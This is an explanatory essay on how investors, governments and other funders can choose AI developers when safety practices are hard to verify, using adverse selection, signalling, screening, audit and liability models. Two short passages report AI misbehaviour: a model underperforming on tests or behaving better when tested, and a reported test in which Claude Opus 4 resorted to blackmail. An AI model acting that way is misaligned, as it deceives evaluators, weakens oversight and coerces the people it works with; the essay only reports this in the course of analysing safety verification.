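# Choosing which AI developers to fund when their safety is hard to verify

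## What funders choose between and what they cannot see

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most of them depend on outside investors, chip suppliers and customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and in November it took the first $11 billion of a further round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That same month, buyers paid about $119.5 billion for shares in its rival Anthropic through a public offering and a concurrent private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Funding on this scale helps determine which companies can afford to build the next generation of systems, and therefore whose safety practices will govern those systems.

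A funder is anyone who allocates money, computing power ("compute") or contracts among AI developers. Funders who care how AI systems turn out have to decide whom to fund, even though they can only partly check how careful a developer is, and checking takes resources. They also have to decide how much to defer to the developer afterwards. Deference means leaving a decision to the developer when the funder could have kept a say in it. Developers usually have a strategic vision, their own view of the best course, which outsiders cannot fully check and may not share. The two decisions are linked because a funder has to choose well at the start unless it has strong powers to intervene after a bad choice.

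### Who the funders are and what they can do

| Funder | What it gives | What it mostly wants | Levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Cash for shares, in successive rounds | A rise in the value of the shares | Board seats, contract terms, refusing the next round |
| Strategic investors (chipmakers, cloud companies) | Cash, often alongside chips or cloud capacity | A return, and the developer's business | Supply terms, the developer's dependence on them |
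| Public shareholders | Cash for listed shares | A return | Votes (if the shares carry any), selling, lawsuits |
| Foundations | Grants, occasionally investments | Progress on their own mission | Grant conditions, paying for independent research |
| Governments giving grants or compute | Money, time on public computers | National capability, public benefit, security | Conditions on the award, and legislation |
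| Procurement bodies | Contracts | A working product at a fair price | Specifications, acceptance tests, cancellation |

These categories overlap. Nairametrics reports that in February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion. Amazon sells cloud capacity and Nvidia sells chips, which are among a developer's largest expenses. When the developer grows, an investor that is also a supplier gains from both its stake and its sales, so it has a reason to prefer speed whatever it believes about the risks. Governments can also pursue national policy through investment. For example, Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up, put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI.

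The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to the investor's power over a company. An ordinary share combines cash-flow rights, the claim on a company's profits, with control rights, the power to decide what the company does. Companies can separate the two, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it has largely done so. Its strategic partners hold mainly Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as the shares sold to the public but generally no vote. The co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the other suppliers who bought $26 billion of Class N shares therefore have commercial influence over Anthropic but almost no voting power.

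Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. This duty is hard to enforce. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty to stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the outside beneficiaries. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. (At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares.) The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least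 every two years, but to the public only if its charter or bylaws require it.

So the legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, at a cost to near-term shareholder value. The permission has some value here, because directors of an ordinary company would find such a decision harder to defend. But the statute gives members of the public who fear harm from the company's systems no right to sue.

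Funders without shares influence developers mainly through conditions. A foundation's grant is usually small compared with the sums above, but it can pay for work that investors have little reason to fund, such as research on how outsiders might check a developer's claims. Governments can attach conditions to grants or computer time, and they are the only funders that can legislate. A procurement body can make tests, insurance or an outside audit a condition of sale, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends. How much influence this gives it depends on how much the developer wants the contract.

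### Why safety quality is hard to see

Safety quality is how far a developer's practices reduce the chance and size of serious harm from its systems, whether or not outsiders can see it. It is a property of the organisation as much as of any one model, and includes guarding models against theft and giving someone the authority to halt a release. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can come from a model that the developer uses only internally, so even a perfect test of the product on the market would miss some of the risk.

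A clean record is the most natural evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence because serious failures are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. Over five years, the careful developer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90% chance. A funder who initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would, after five clean years, be about 52% confident that it was careful.

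Testing is better than waiting, but it covers only part of a system's behaviour. Testers try some thousands of requests or tasks, and users will try many more, with tools and combinations the testers did not think of. Public reports of tests seldom give the exact conditions, and Brundage and colleagues add that readers cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers hold the data that would settle such questions. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon could help someone build one. Outside assessors who get access usually work under a private contract, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing and scope of their work and what they may publish.

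An assessor's findings also go out of date. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues think a correct finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". If a funder studies a developer for three months before investing, the company may work differently by the time the money arrives.

A sufficiently capable model may perform worse on a test than it could, or behave better under test conditions than in ordinary use, a problem with few parallels in other industries. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability and did not display it. Telling these apart requires access to the model's internal workings or its training history, which the developer controls.

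Outsiders can still learn something about safety quality. Brundage and colleagues record that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But a funder's view is partial and expensive to obtain, and the developer decides much of what it includes.

### Hidden type and hidden action

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, publish identical policies, promising to test every new model for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model whose safeguards fail. Alder's managers mean it and would accept a six-month delay, while Birch's managers would look for a reading of the policy that allowed the release. The two developers differ in their hidden type, which is a lasting trait, such as how much a developer cares about safety, that the funder cannot see before choosing.

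Hidden types cause adverse selection, in which the worse candidates crowd out the better ones. In George Akerlof's standard example, the used-car market, buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Alder is in the position of those owners. It pays for real testing and delays, while Birch makes the same promises but spends less and can offer investors a faster product. Brundage and colleagues expect this pattern in frontier AI wherever nobody credible checks the claims. It harms both Alder and any funder who would have paid for Alder's care.

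Now suppose that the managers of both companies care equally, and that Alder has already received its money. A rival releases a better model. Alder's managers move computers from the safety team to the next product and shorten testing from eight weeks to two, but leave the published policy unchanged. This is hidden action, which is what a developer does after the money arrives that the funder cannot see. It creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because nobody can observe or reward that care. Picking developers with good values reduces the problem but does not remove it, because decent managers also respond to pressure.

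Hidden characteristics and hidden actions call for different remedies. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) sets these out for a company adopting a language model. It proposes screening and signalling for hidden characteristics. In screening, the buyer works to find out more, and in signalling, the other side volunteers information. For hidden actions, it proposes monitoring and incentives. The paper is a conceptual framework and tests none of this, and its agent is the model itself, but the same matching applies to funders and developers. A funder that spends everything on scrutiny before investing has no protection against the shortened tests. One that plans only to monitor may find that it has funded Birch. When something goes wrong, an outsider can have trouble telling which of the two problems caused it.

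### Safety as a credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good in 1973, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it. Car repair and surgery are the usual examples. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their relatives, the people best able to judge the advice.

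Much of what an AI developer sells is a search or experience good, which customers can judge before buying or through use. They find out quickly whether a model writes working code, and they notice some safety failures, such as a chatbot that leaks their data. Protection against rare and severe harm is a credence good, which neither customers nor investors can easily judge even after the product is in use, because a year without such harm may mean that the developer was careful or just lucky.

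In their 2006 model, Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that sellers of credence goods have reason to behave honestly under a few conditions. One that bears directly on AI is that either the buyer can verify what work the seller did or the seller is liable when the work proves insufficient. Every earlier model they review assumes at least one of the two. Both are weak for AI catastrophes, because outsiders can verify little of the safety work and a company can pay damages only up to what it has. Developers could then do too little work or charge for work they didn't do, as dishonest repair shops do. In AI, this would mean thin testing and safety claims with nothing behind them.

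Funders of AI developers face a harder problem than a mechanic's customers do. A mechanic knows what the car needs, but AI developers do not fully understand the risks of their own systems, so even an honest developer may be unable to say how much safety work is enough.

### Costs that fall on other people

Even a funder that could see everything might buy too little safety, because most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who are neither investors in the developer nor its customers. This is an externality, a cost of a transaction that falls on people who took no part in it.

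Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion to cut the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. That reduction would be worth $20 billion to the world but only $1 billion to shareholders, who can lose no more than the $1 trillion their shares are worth. A perfectly informed investor who cared only about returns would therefore vote against the spending. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls a company in this position judgment-proof, since its assets could not cover the damages a court might award. He also finds that market forces give companies more reason to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers than accidents that hurt everyone else.

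*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues that developers do not account for catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release or scale models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a structured survey of 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers and governance bodies and judged the public to be the most exposed. Even in a scenario where companies and governments took all cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 risks. These are judgements, and there is no record of such events to check them against.

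Competition can make the externality worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy a system worth *V*. The leader takes a share 1 − *S* and the follower takes *S*. Deployment costs the leader *I*, the system proves safe with probability *π*, and a catastrophe costs each developer *D*. The expected payoff is therefore (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* from leading and *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D* from following. The catastrophe term cancels because it is the same in both, so a developer prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I* / (*π*(1 − 2*S*)). With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.2, that threshold is about 18.5, whatever the value of *D*. A penalty of 50 that only the deployer of an unsafe system pays would raise it to about 27.8. The paper suggests triggering the penalty when a developer deploys without independent safety certification,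 well before any catastrophe.

*D* cancels out only under the strong assumption that if a developer holds back, its rival will deploy something equally risky, leaving the danger unchanged. If waiting would make the world safer, *D* does not cancel out.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers that release risky models could lose their users' trust, and over the longer term this risk might outweigh the pressure to hurry. The report also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Concern for reputation probably restrains developers most when people can see a harm and trace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds private incentives weaker where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

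How much the externality distorts a choice depends on the funder. A venture fund counts its own returns. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would bear more of the damage, but only the part that shows up in share prices. Foundations and governments can count harm to anyone, which in principle makes them better judges of how much safety is worth paying for. But governments also compete with each other, and the 2026 report warns that a country may hesitate to impose precautions that slow its domestic developers if it thinks other countries will not do the same.

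## What a developer can credibly signal

Even a funder that considers harm to everyone has to tell Alder from Birch before it can favour the careful one. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to fund both kinds of developer or neither, and the better choice depends on how common careful developers are.

### The lemons argument

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how adverse selection can feed on itself. (A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) His argument carries over to funding in a few steps:

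1. Funders cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so they offer both the same terms.
2. Those terms reflect the average applicant. They are too generous for the careless and too harsh for the careful.
3. Some careful developers turn the money down, or stop being careful.
4. The average applicant is now worse, so funders offer worse terms and more careful developers leave.

In Akerlof's example, this continues until no cars are sold. Car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

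Funding can survive if enough applicants are careful. Suppose that funding a careful developer is worth +30 to the funder and funding a careless one is worth −50. If a share *q* of applicants is careful, funding an applicant blind is worth 30*q* − 50(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 62.5%. With 70 careful developers among 100 applicants, blind funding is worth +6 per applicant. If 20 of the careful ones withdraw, 50 of the remaining 80 are careful, or exactly 62.5%, and blind funding is worth nothing on average. If one more careful developer leaves, a sensible funder stops, and 49 careful developers go unfunded, though funding them would have benefited both sides. Akerlof counts this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

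The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count. A government that valued funding a careless developer at −500, because of the harm, would want 94% of applicants to be careful. A venture fund might value the same developer at +40 because it expects the developer to grow faster and other people to bear the damage. That fund would gain from funding either kind of developer, so it has no lemons problem as far as safety is concerned. This may partly explain why money has poured into AI, whereas Akerlof's market dries up. Or investors may think most leading developers are careful enough. The size of the funding rounds is consistent with either explanation.

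Akerlof also describes remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, which helps little if the seller could not pay a large claim. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, but only for failures they notice. A licence is only as reliable as the body that grants it. Personal knowledge of the other party is a less formal remedy. In Akerlof's account of Indian villages, moneylenders charged far higher rates than city banks, but the banks could not easily undercut them. The moneylenders knew the borrowers, while an outsider offering cheaper loans would have attracted the worst ones. Investors who back founders they have known for years rely on the same kind of knowledge, but a funder without those connections cannot.

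### When a signal separates the types

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how the better-informed side of a market could prove its quality. Employers in his model can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, education does not raise productivity, but each unit costs productive applicants half as much as it costs the others, so some levels of education are worthwhile only for productive applicants.

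For funding, let *V* be what a developer gains if funders believe it is careful. Sending a signal of size *s* costs a careful developer *c*(careful) × *s* and a careless one *c*(careless) × *s*. The careless developer stays out if the signal would cost it at least *V*, and the careful one sends it if the cost is at most *V*. So the signal can separate them when

*V* / *c*(careless) ≤ *s* ≤ *V* / *c*(careful).

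The careful developer's costs could be lower because it would have done much of the testing anyway, because it has less to hide from an inspector, or because its managers value the extra safety for its own sake. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money and time. If each unit of the signal costs the careful developer 1 and the other developer 3, the signal must be at least 3.3 when *V* = 10 and at least 6.7 when *V* = 20.

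This is a problem for any signal of fixed size when funding rounds are growing. Suppose an outside review has size 5 and would cost a careless developer 15. If *V*, the gain from being thought careful, is 10, that developer refuses the review. Once *V* passes 15, the careless developer pays for the review too, and funders learn nothing from seeing one. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November 2026. If *V* grew at a similar rate, some signals that were informative in March no longer were by November. But *V* can be much smaller than the round itself. A developer that could raise nearly all the money anyway has little to gain from an expensive signal, so it won't pay for one even if it is careful.

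A signal can therefore be expensive without separating the two types. A large donation to a safety charity costs both types the same amount, so it separates them only if the careful type cares more about the charity's work. Spence points out that signals must also be available in useful sizes. If *V* = 10 and the only available signals have sizes 2 and 12, both types will send only the small one.

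### Pooling and cheap talk

Economists call it pooling when both types behave alike. Pooling can last either because the average applicant already gets a good enough offer, so nobody sends the signal, or because funders treat the signal's absence as a bad sign, so everybody sends it. With *V* = 10 and the same costs as before, both types would be willing to send a signal smaller than 3.3. If 70% of applicants are careful, funders can keep funding everyone who sends it, and developers keep sending a costly signal that carries no information. If only 60% are careful, the average applicant is worth −2, so funders have to require a larger signal.

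Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. It can still inform when both sides want the same thing. For example, a developer has little reason to mislead a foundation about which of two research tools it would use more. But it has an obvious reason to exaggerate how careful it is, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others know they have an incentive to bluff. "We take safety seriously" is therefore cheap talk, while "We gave this outside laboratory the model eight weeks before release" is more credible if the laboratory can contradict it and somebody would punish the lie.

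### Screening by the terms on offer

A funder can screen developers instead of waiting for signals. It can use tests, such as the adversarial attacks that Kaltenpoth and Müller recommend to buyers of language models, or offer terms that a careless developer would rather refuse. Kurlat and Scheuer point out that economists have traditionally called the problem signalling or screening depending on which side proposes the contract.

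Suppose a funder offers a grant worth 10 to the developer, who must agree to pay a penalty *F* if an agreed outside test finds a serious fault within two years. A careful developer expects a 5% chance of failing, and a careless one expects a 40% chance. The careless developer declines if 0.4*F* is more than 10, and the careful one accepts if 0.05*F* is less than 10. If the penalty is between 25 and 200, only the careful developer accepts, so the funder can tell the two apart before anyone runs the test.

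The offer works only if someone can observe the fault later and the developer can pay the penalty. Funders may never observe how well a developer guards against catastrophe, so the terms have to depend on something they can observe, and a developer may learn to meet those terms without becoming safer. Competition between funders also weakens screening. A penalty of 40 costs even the careful developer 2 on average, so that developer will prefer another funder's unconditional offer unless the first funder adds at least 2 to its own.

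Funders usually have some knowledge of their own in addition to what a developer signals. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) models signalling to buyers who have varying amounts of direct but imperfect information. For example, a chipmaker that works with a developer's engineers every week can judge the developer better than a pension fund reading the prospectus.

### Developers that are rich and careless

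So far the developers have differed only in care. They also differ in wealth, and a sum that would ruin a small company can be trivial for a large one. Suppose poor developers still face costs of 1 and 3 per unit, but a rich developer minds losing each dollar only 30% as much. With *V* = 10 for all of them, they behave as follows.

| Developer | Felt cost per unit of signal | Largest signal it would send |
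|---|---|---|
| Rich and careful | 0.3 | 33.3 |
| Rich and careless | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Poor and careful | 1 | 10 |
| Poor and careless | 3 | 3.3 |

When all developers were poor, a signal of 5 perfectly separated careful developers from careless ones. When some developers are rich, the rich, careless ones send it too. Requiring a signal of 10.5 is even worse, because it excludes poor, careful developers and still admits rich, careless ones. Above 11.1, only rich, careful developers apply.

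Spence mentions that random variation in signalling costs stops employers from sorting applicants perfectly. Differences in wealth could make developers even harder to sort if careless ones tend to be richer, perhaps because they released products sooner and spent less on testing. Funders can compare developers of similar size, or look at signals that grow with the company, such as committing a fixed share of its computing power. Even then, funders can only tell developers apart if the commitment burdens careless ones more than careful ones.

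### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies signalling to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backed down. Its four kinds of costly signal match those Quek derived for international relations by asking whether the sender bears the loss now or later, and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next.

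| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them later | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

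This typology comes from the study of disputes between states. A state determined to defend a territory may spend more to prove it than a bluffing state would, because it values the territory more. But Birch wants funding just as much as Alder does. A sunk cost can distinguish them only if it is higher for Birch, so the funder has to consider how much more Birch would have to pay, as well as the total cost.

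A high total may still impress people. In December 2017 Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another over territory, and varied the kind of signal and its cost (0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale). Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when the cost was low, while tying hands, sunk costs and installment costs did so only when it was high. The participants were members of the public judging a hypothetical international dispute, and the experiments measured whether they believed a signal, not whether they were right to. I expect professional investors to be more sceptical, but the experiments didn't test that.

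### Published safety policies

Birch can write a safety policy with almost no effort, since it can copy Alder's. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is close to pooling, and once the law requires such a document, funders can't infer anything about a developer's motives from its having one.

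A published policy can still be informative if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. Suppose Alder expects to break its promises with probability 10% and Birch with probability 80%, and either would face a penalty *B* for a breach. If publishing is worth *V* = 10, Birch will decline to publish only if its expected penalty, 0.8*B*, is more than 10, so *B* has to exceed 12.5. Imposing such a penalty requires outsiders who can recognise a breach and will act on it. The Future of Life Institute finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits, which should make a breach harder to hide.

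Developers can also withdraw a promise before they have to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards lag behind, and investors still bought its shares on a huge scale that November. They might have paid more or less if it had kept the pledge, but dropping it was clearly not ruinous.

Publishing test results has a different weakness, because it can hurt careful developers more than careless ones. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page report on its Claude Opus 4 model, and headlines focused on a test in which the model resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Thorough testing turns up more embarrassing results, so publishing may hurt Alder more than Birch, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Funders can counter this by treating silence as a bad sign. If every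 developer had results and could prove them, nearly all would then have to publish. But Birch may not have run the test, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish a developer with no results from one that is hiding them.

### Delayed releases

Delaying a release costs a developer money. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that developers have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their margins, so every week of delay shortens the time they have to recover their costs. The loss also tends to grow with a developer's revenue, so delay is more likely than a fixed-size review to remain a meaningful signal as companies grow.

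Suppose a week's delay costs either developer $1 billion, but Alder's managers value the extra testing at $700 million a week. Alder's net cost is then $300 million a week, and Birch's is $1 billion. If looking careful is worth $10 billion to either developer, only Alder would gain from a delay of between 10 and about 33 weeks. Both would gain from a shorter delay, so funders couldn't use one to tell them apart.

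Funders may struggle to tell why a release is late. A developer whose model isn't ready, or that lacks the chips to serve it, can call the delay caution without giving up anything extra. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If so, the restriction is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, described in the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, looks more voluntary. But selected partners still got access, and a reputation for having built something too powerful to release may attract investors.

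CSET's case study of language models treats Anthropic's earlier delay of its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. Quek warns that when a sender is able to stop paying installments, it needs some other commitment to make the signal credible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raises the same doubt about OpenAI's pause in August 2026, and finds no assurance that developers will give themselves enough time. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, what matters is that developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. That standard is sensible for the public, which is safer either way, but a funder judging a developer's character needs to know whether the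 developer chose to take the time or was forced to.

### Binding charters and refused contracts

A charter constrains a developer if it gives someone else the power to overrule its managers. Birch should expect to be overruled more often than Alder does, so it has more to lose by adopting such a charter. Public benefit status alone hardly gives anyone that power, because the duty it imposes is difficult to enforce.

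Some charters may even appeal to careless founders who want control, because provisions that protect a mission from investors can also protect founders from investors. Provisions that bind the founders themselves are more revealing. A funder would want to know whether the mission guardian (the body with power to put the mission above investors' returns) can dismiss the chief executive, whether it gets information without going through management, and who can amend its powers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's claim that Anthropic's trust and board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The critic thinks fundraising and competition drive decisions more than the formal safeguards do. Anthropic's trust does elect a majority of the board, so its formal power is considerable. How much a careless management would lose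 under this arrangement depends on whether the trustees would use that power against it.

A developer that refuses a contract loses revenue immediately, and the losses can grow. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a national security directive of 5 June 2026 required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some policy experts see the directive as a response to that dispute. A careless developer with large government sales would see no point in giving up that revenue, but one with few government customers could refuse at little expense and benefit from the publicity.

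Refusal is also evidence of only one kind of care. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A developer that gives up revenue to keep limits on the use of its models has shown that it values those limits, but it may still guard its models badly or test them too briefly. The directive also screens developers by selecting those that accept the government's terms of use. This serves a government that wants control over its own tools, but it may drive away developers whose limits would have protected the public.

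### Whether signalling wastes resources

A developer that spends money on looking careful has less to spend on being careful. In Spence's example, education uses up resources without making anybody more productive, and if half the applicants are productive, everyone would be better off without signalling. The loss could be worse in AI, because safety staff are scarce. A developer might move its best people from protecting models against theft, which outsiders rarely see, to writing reports for outsiders to read.

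Spence accepts that sorting people into the right jobs has a value of its own, and that value can be large. The funder in the earlier example gains 30 from a careful developer and loses 50 from a careless one. If 70% of applicants are careful, telling them apart raises the funder's average gain from 6 to 21 per applicant. The smallest separating signal costs careful developers 3.3 each, or about 2.3 per applicant. If 95% are careful, sorting adds only 2.5 per applicant, less than the roughly 3.2 that the signals cost. So the objection is right when careless developers are rare and do modest harm, but much weaker when one careless developer could do enormous damage.

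Funders can also reduce waste by asking only for the evidence they need to tell careful developers from careless ones. Asking for more uses up resources without improving the sorting, so funders that agree on one set of evidence will do better than funders that each invent their own. They can also favour signals that themselves make systems safer, such as outside testing before release. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that signals can help steer the whole sector towards more or less beneficial outcomes, so their effects go beyond the funder who reads them. However, careless developers will also adopt a safety measure that recovers its cost, which benefits the public but means funders can no longer use that measure to identify careful developers.

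The easiest evidence to get is often a developer's past conduct. Spence distinguishes signals, which an applicant can change, from indices, which it cannot. A past record is an index. Birch cannot change the fact that it skipped tests last year. But once it knows that funders are reading its record, it can start managing what they will see, so its conduct from before that point deserves more weight.

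## Audits, penalties and staged funding in contract theory

A developer with a spotless record can still change how it works after it receives funding. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements affect behaviour when one side knows more than the other, offers funders several remedies for this kind of hidden action. All of them require someone to observe the developer, but they differ in what must be observed.

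### Paying to check a claim

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when an investor should pay to check a company's reports. In his model, the company knows its own return, but the investor can learn it only through a costly audit. They agree in advance which reports will trigger an audit. Without an audit, the company would report whichever return let it pay the least, so the payment must be the same for every unaudited report. The best fixed rule is therefore a flat payment, with an audit only when the company reports a low return. This resembles ordinary debt, with bankruptcy as the audit.

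A lender doesn't need to check good news, because a borrower who owes a flat sum gains nothing by exaggerating its profits. AI developers, however, attract money by reporting that their safety tests went well, so a funder has to check good news. Nearly all the reports will be good, and auditing every one would be expensive. But Townsend also shows that random audits can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule for when to audit. A developer that cannot predict which reports the funder will check has to be careful with all of them.

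Auditing is harder in AI than in his model, where an audit always reveals the truth and the company's return depends on luck rather than on how carefully it worked.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier example, Alder's managers cut testing from eight weeks to two when a rival released a better model. Let *G* be what Alder gains by doing this, *a* the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the cut, and *F* the penalty. Cutting corners doesn't pay if

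*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If the gain is $200 million, the funder audits half the time and an audit detects 40% of violations, then *F* has to be at least $1 billion, five times the gain. Doubling the detection rate to 80% would halve the minimum penalty to $500 million. If the funder audited one time in ten, with detection still at 40%, the minimum would rise to $5 billion. The penalty can be any loss to Alder, such as a fine, a cancelled contract or being denied the next round of funding.

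A second auditor helps if it runs different tests from the first, but adds almost nothing if it runs the same ones. Two independent audits that each detect 40% of violations together detect 64%, which lowers the necessary penalty to $625 million.

For AI developers, even 40% may be optimistic. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. With a 10% detection rate, the penalty in the example would be $4 billion. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, since an auditor that depends on the developer for its next job has a reason to find little. (A field trial in India tested this by changing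 who chose and paid the auditors.)

Audits can also result in false accusations against careful developers. If that happens in 5% of audits, a careful developer facing the $1 billion penalty expects to lose $25 million. The funder can reduce this loss only by making audits more accurate, because if it audited less often, it would have to raise the penalty in proportion.

Deterrence depends on how likely managers think they are to be caught. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in the AI industry because it is young and full of startups. A penalty would have to be $4 billion to deter managers who wrongly think that an audit detects 10% of violations, even if the true rate were 40%.

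Some funders also have little reason to impose the penalty. An investor with a 10% stake gains $20 million if the company gains $200 million by cutting corners, and loses $100 million if the company pays a $1 billion fine to someone else. A procurement body has no such stake, but it may need the product badly enough to overlook a breach.

### Penalties the developer cannot pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish companies that escape liability because nobody catches them from companies that cannot pay. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but only until it exceeds what the company owns.

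In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. A company with assets *y* smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. For example, a developer with $100 billion of assets that might cause $500 billion of harm bears at most 20% of the damage.

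Such a developer would skip a $150 million precaution that cut the yearly chance of that harm from 0.2% to 0.1%, because the precaution would save it only $100 million in expected payments. This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. The precaution would then save the developer its whole expected payment of $200 million, so it would spend the $150 million. Shavell therefore finds that negligence rules work better when assets are low. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability works better when care costs money instead of effort. A negligence rule also requires a court to know how much care was enough, which even AI developers may not know.

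Smaller developers can run out of money after much smaller accidents. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services that are often sold by young companies with limited funds and that also restrict their liability in their terms of service. These terms can limit what a company pays to less than its assets would cover. Even a highly valued AI startup may have little to pay victims with because, as Trout observes, much of its value lies in its staff and in intangible assets such as algorithms, which may be worth little if the company fails.

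Funders can partly avoid the problem by penalising breaches of an agreement instead of waiting for harm. The $1 billion penalty for shortened tests depends on Alder's $200 million gain and the chance of detection, not on the $500 billion of harm that the tests might prevent, and a developer with $100 billion could pay it. But the funder must know in advance which practices matter and write them into the contract, and a developer can follow every term and still cause a disaster that nobody foresaw.

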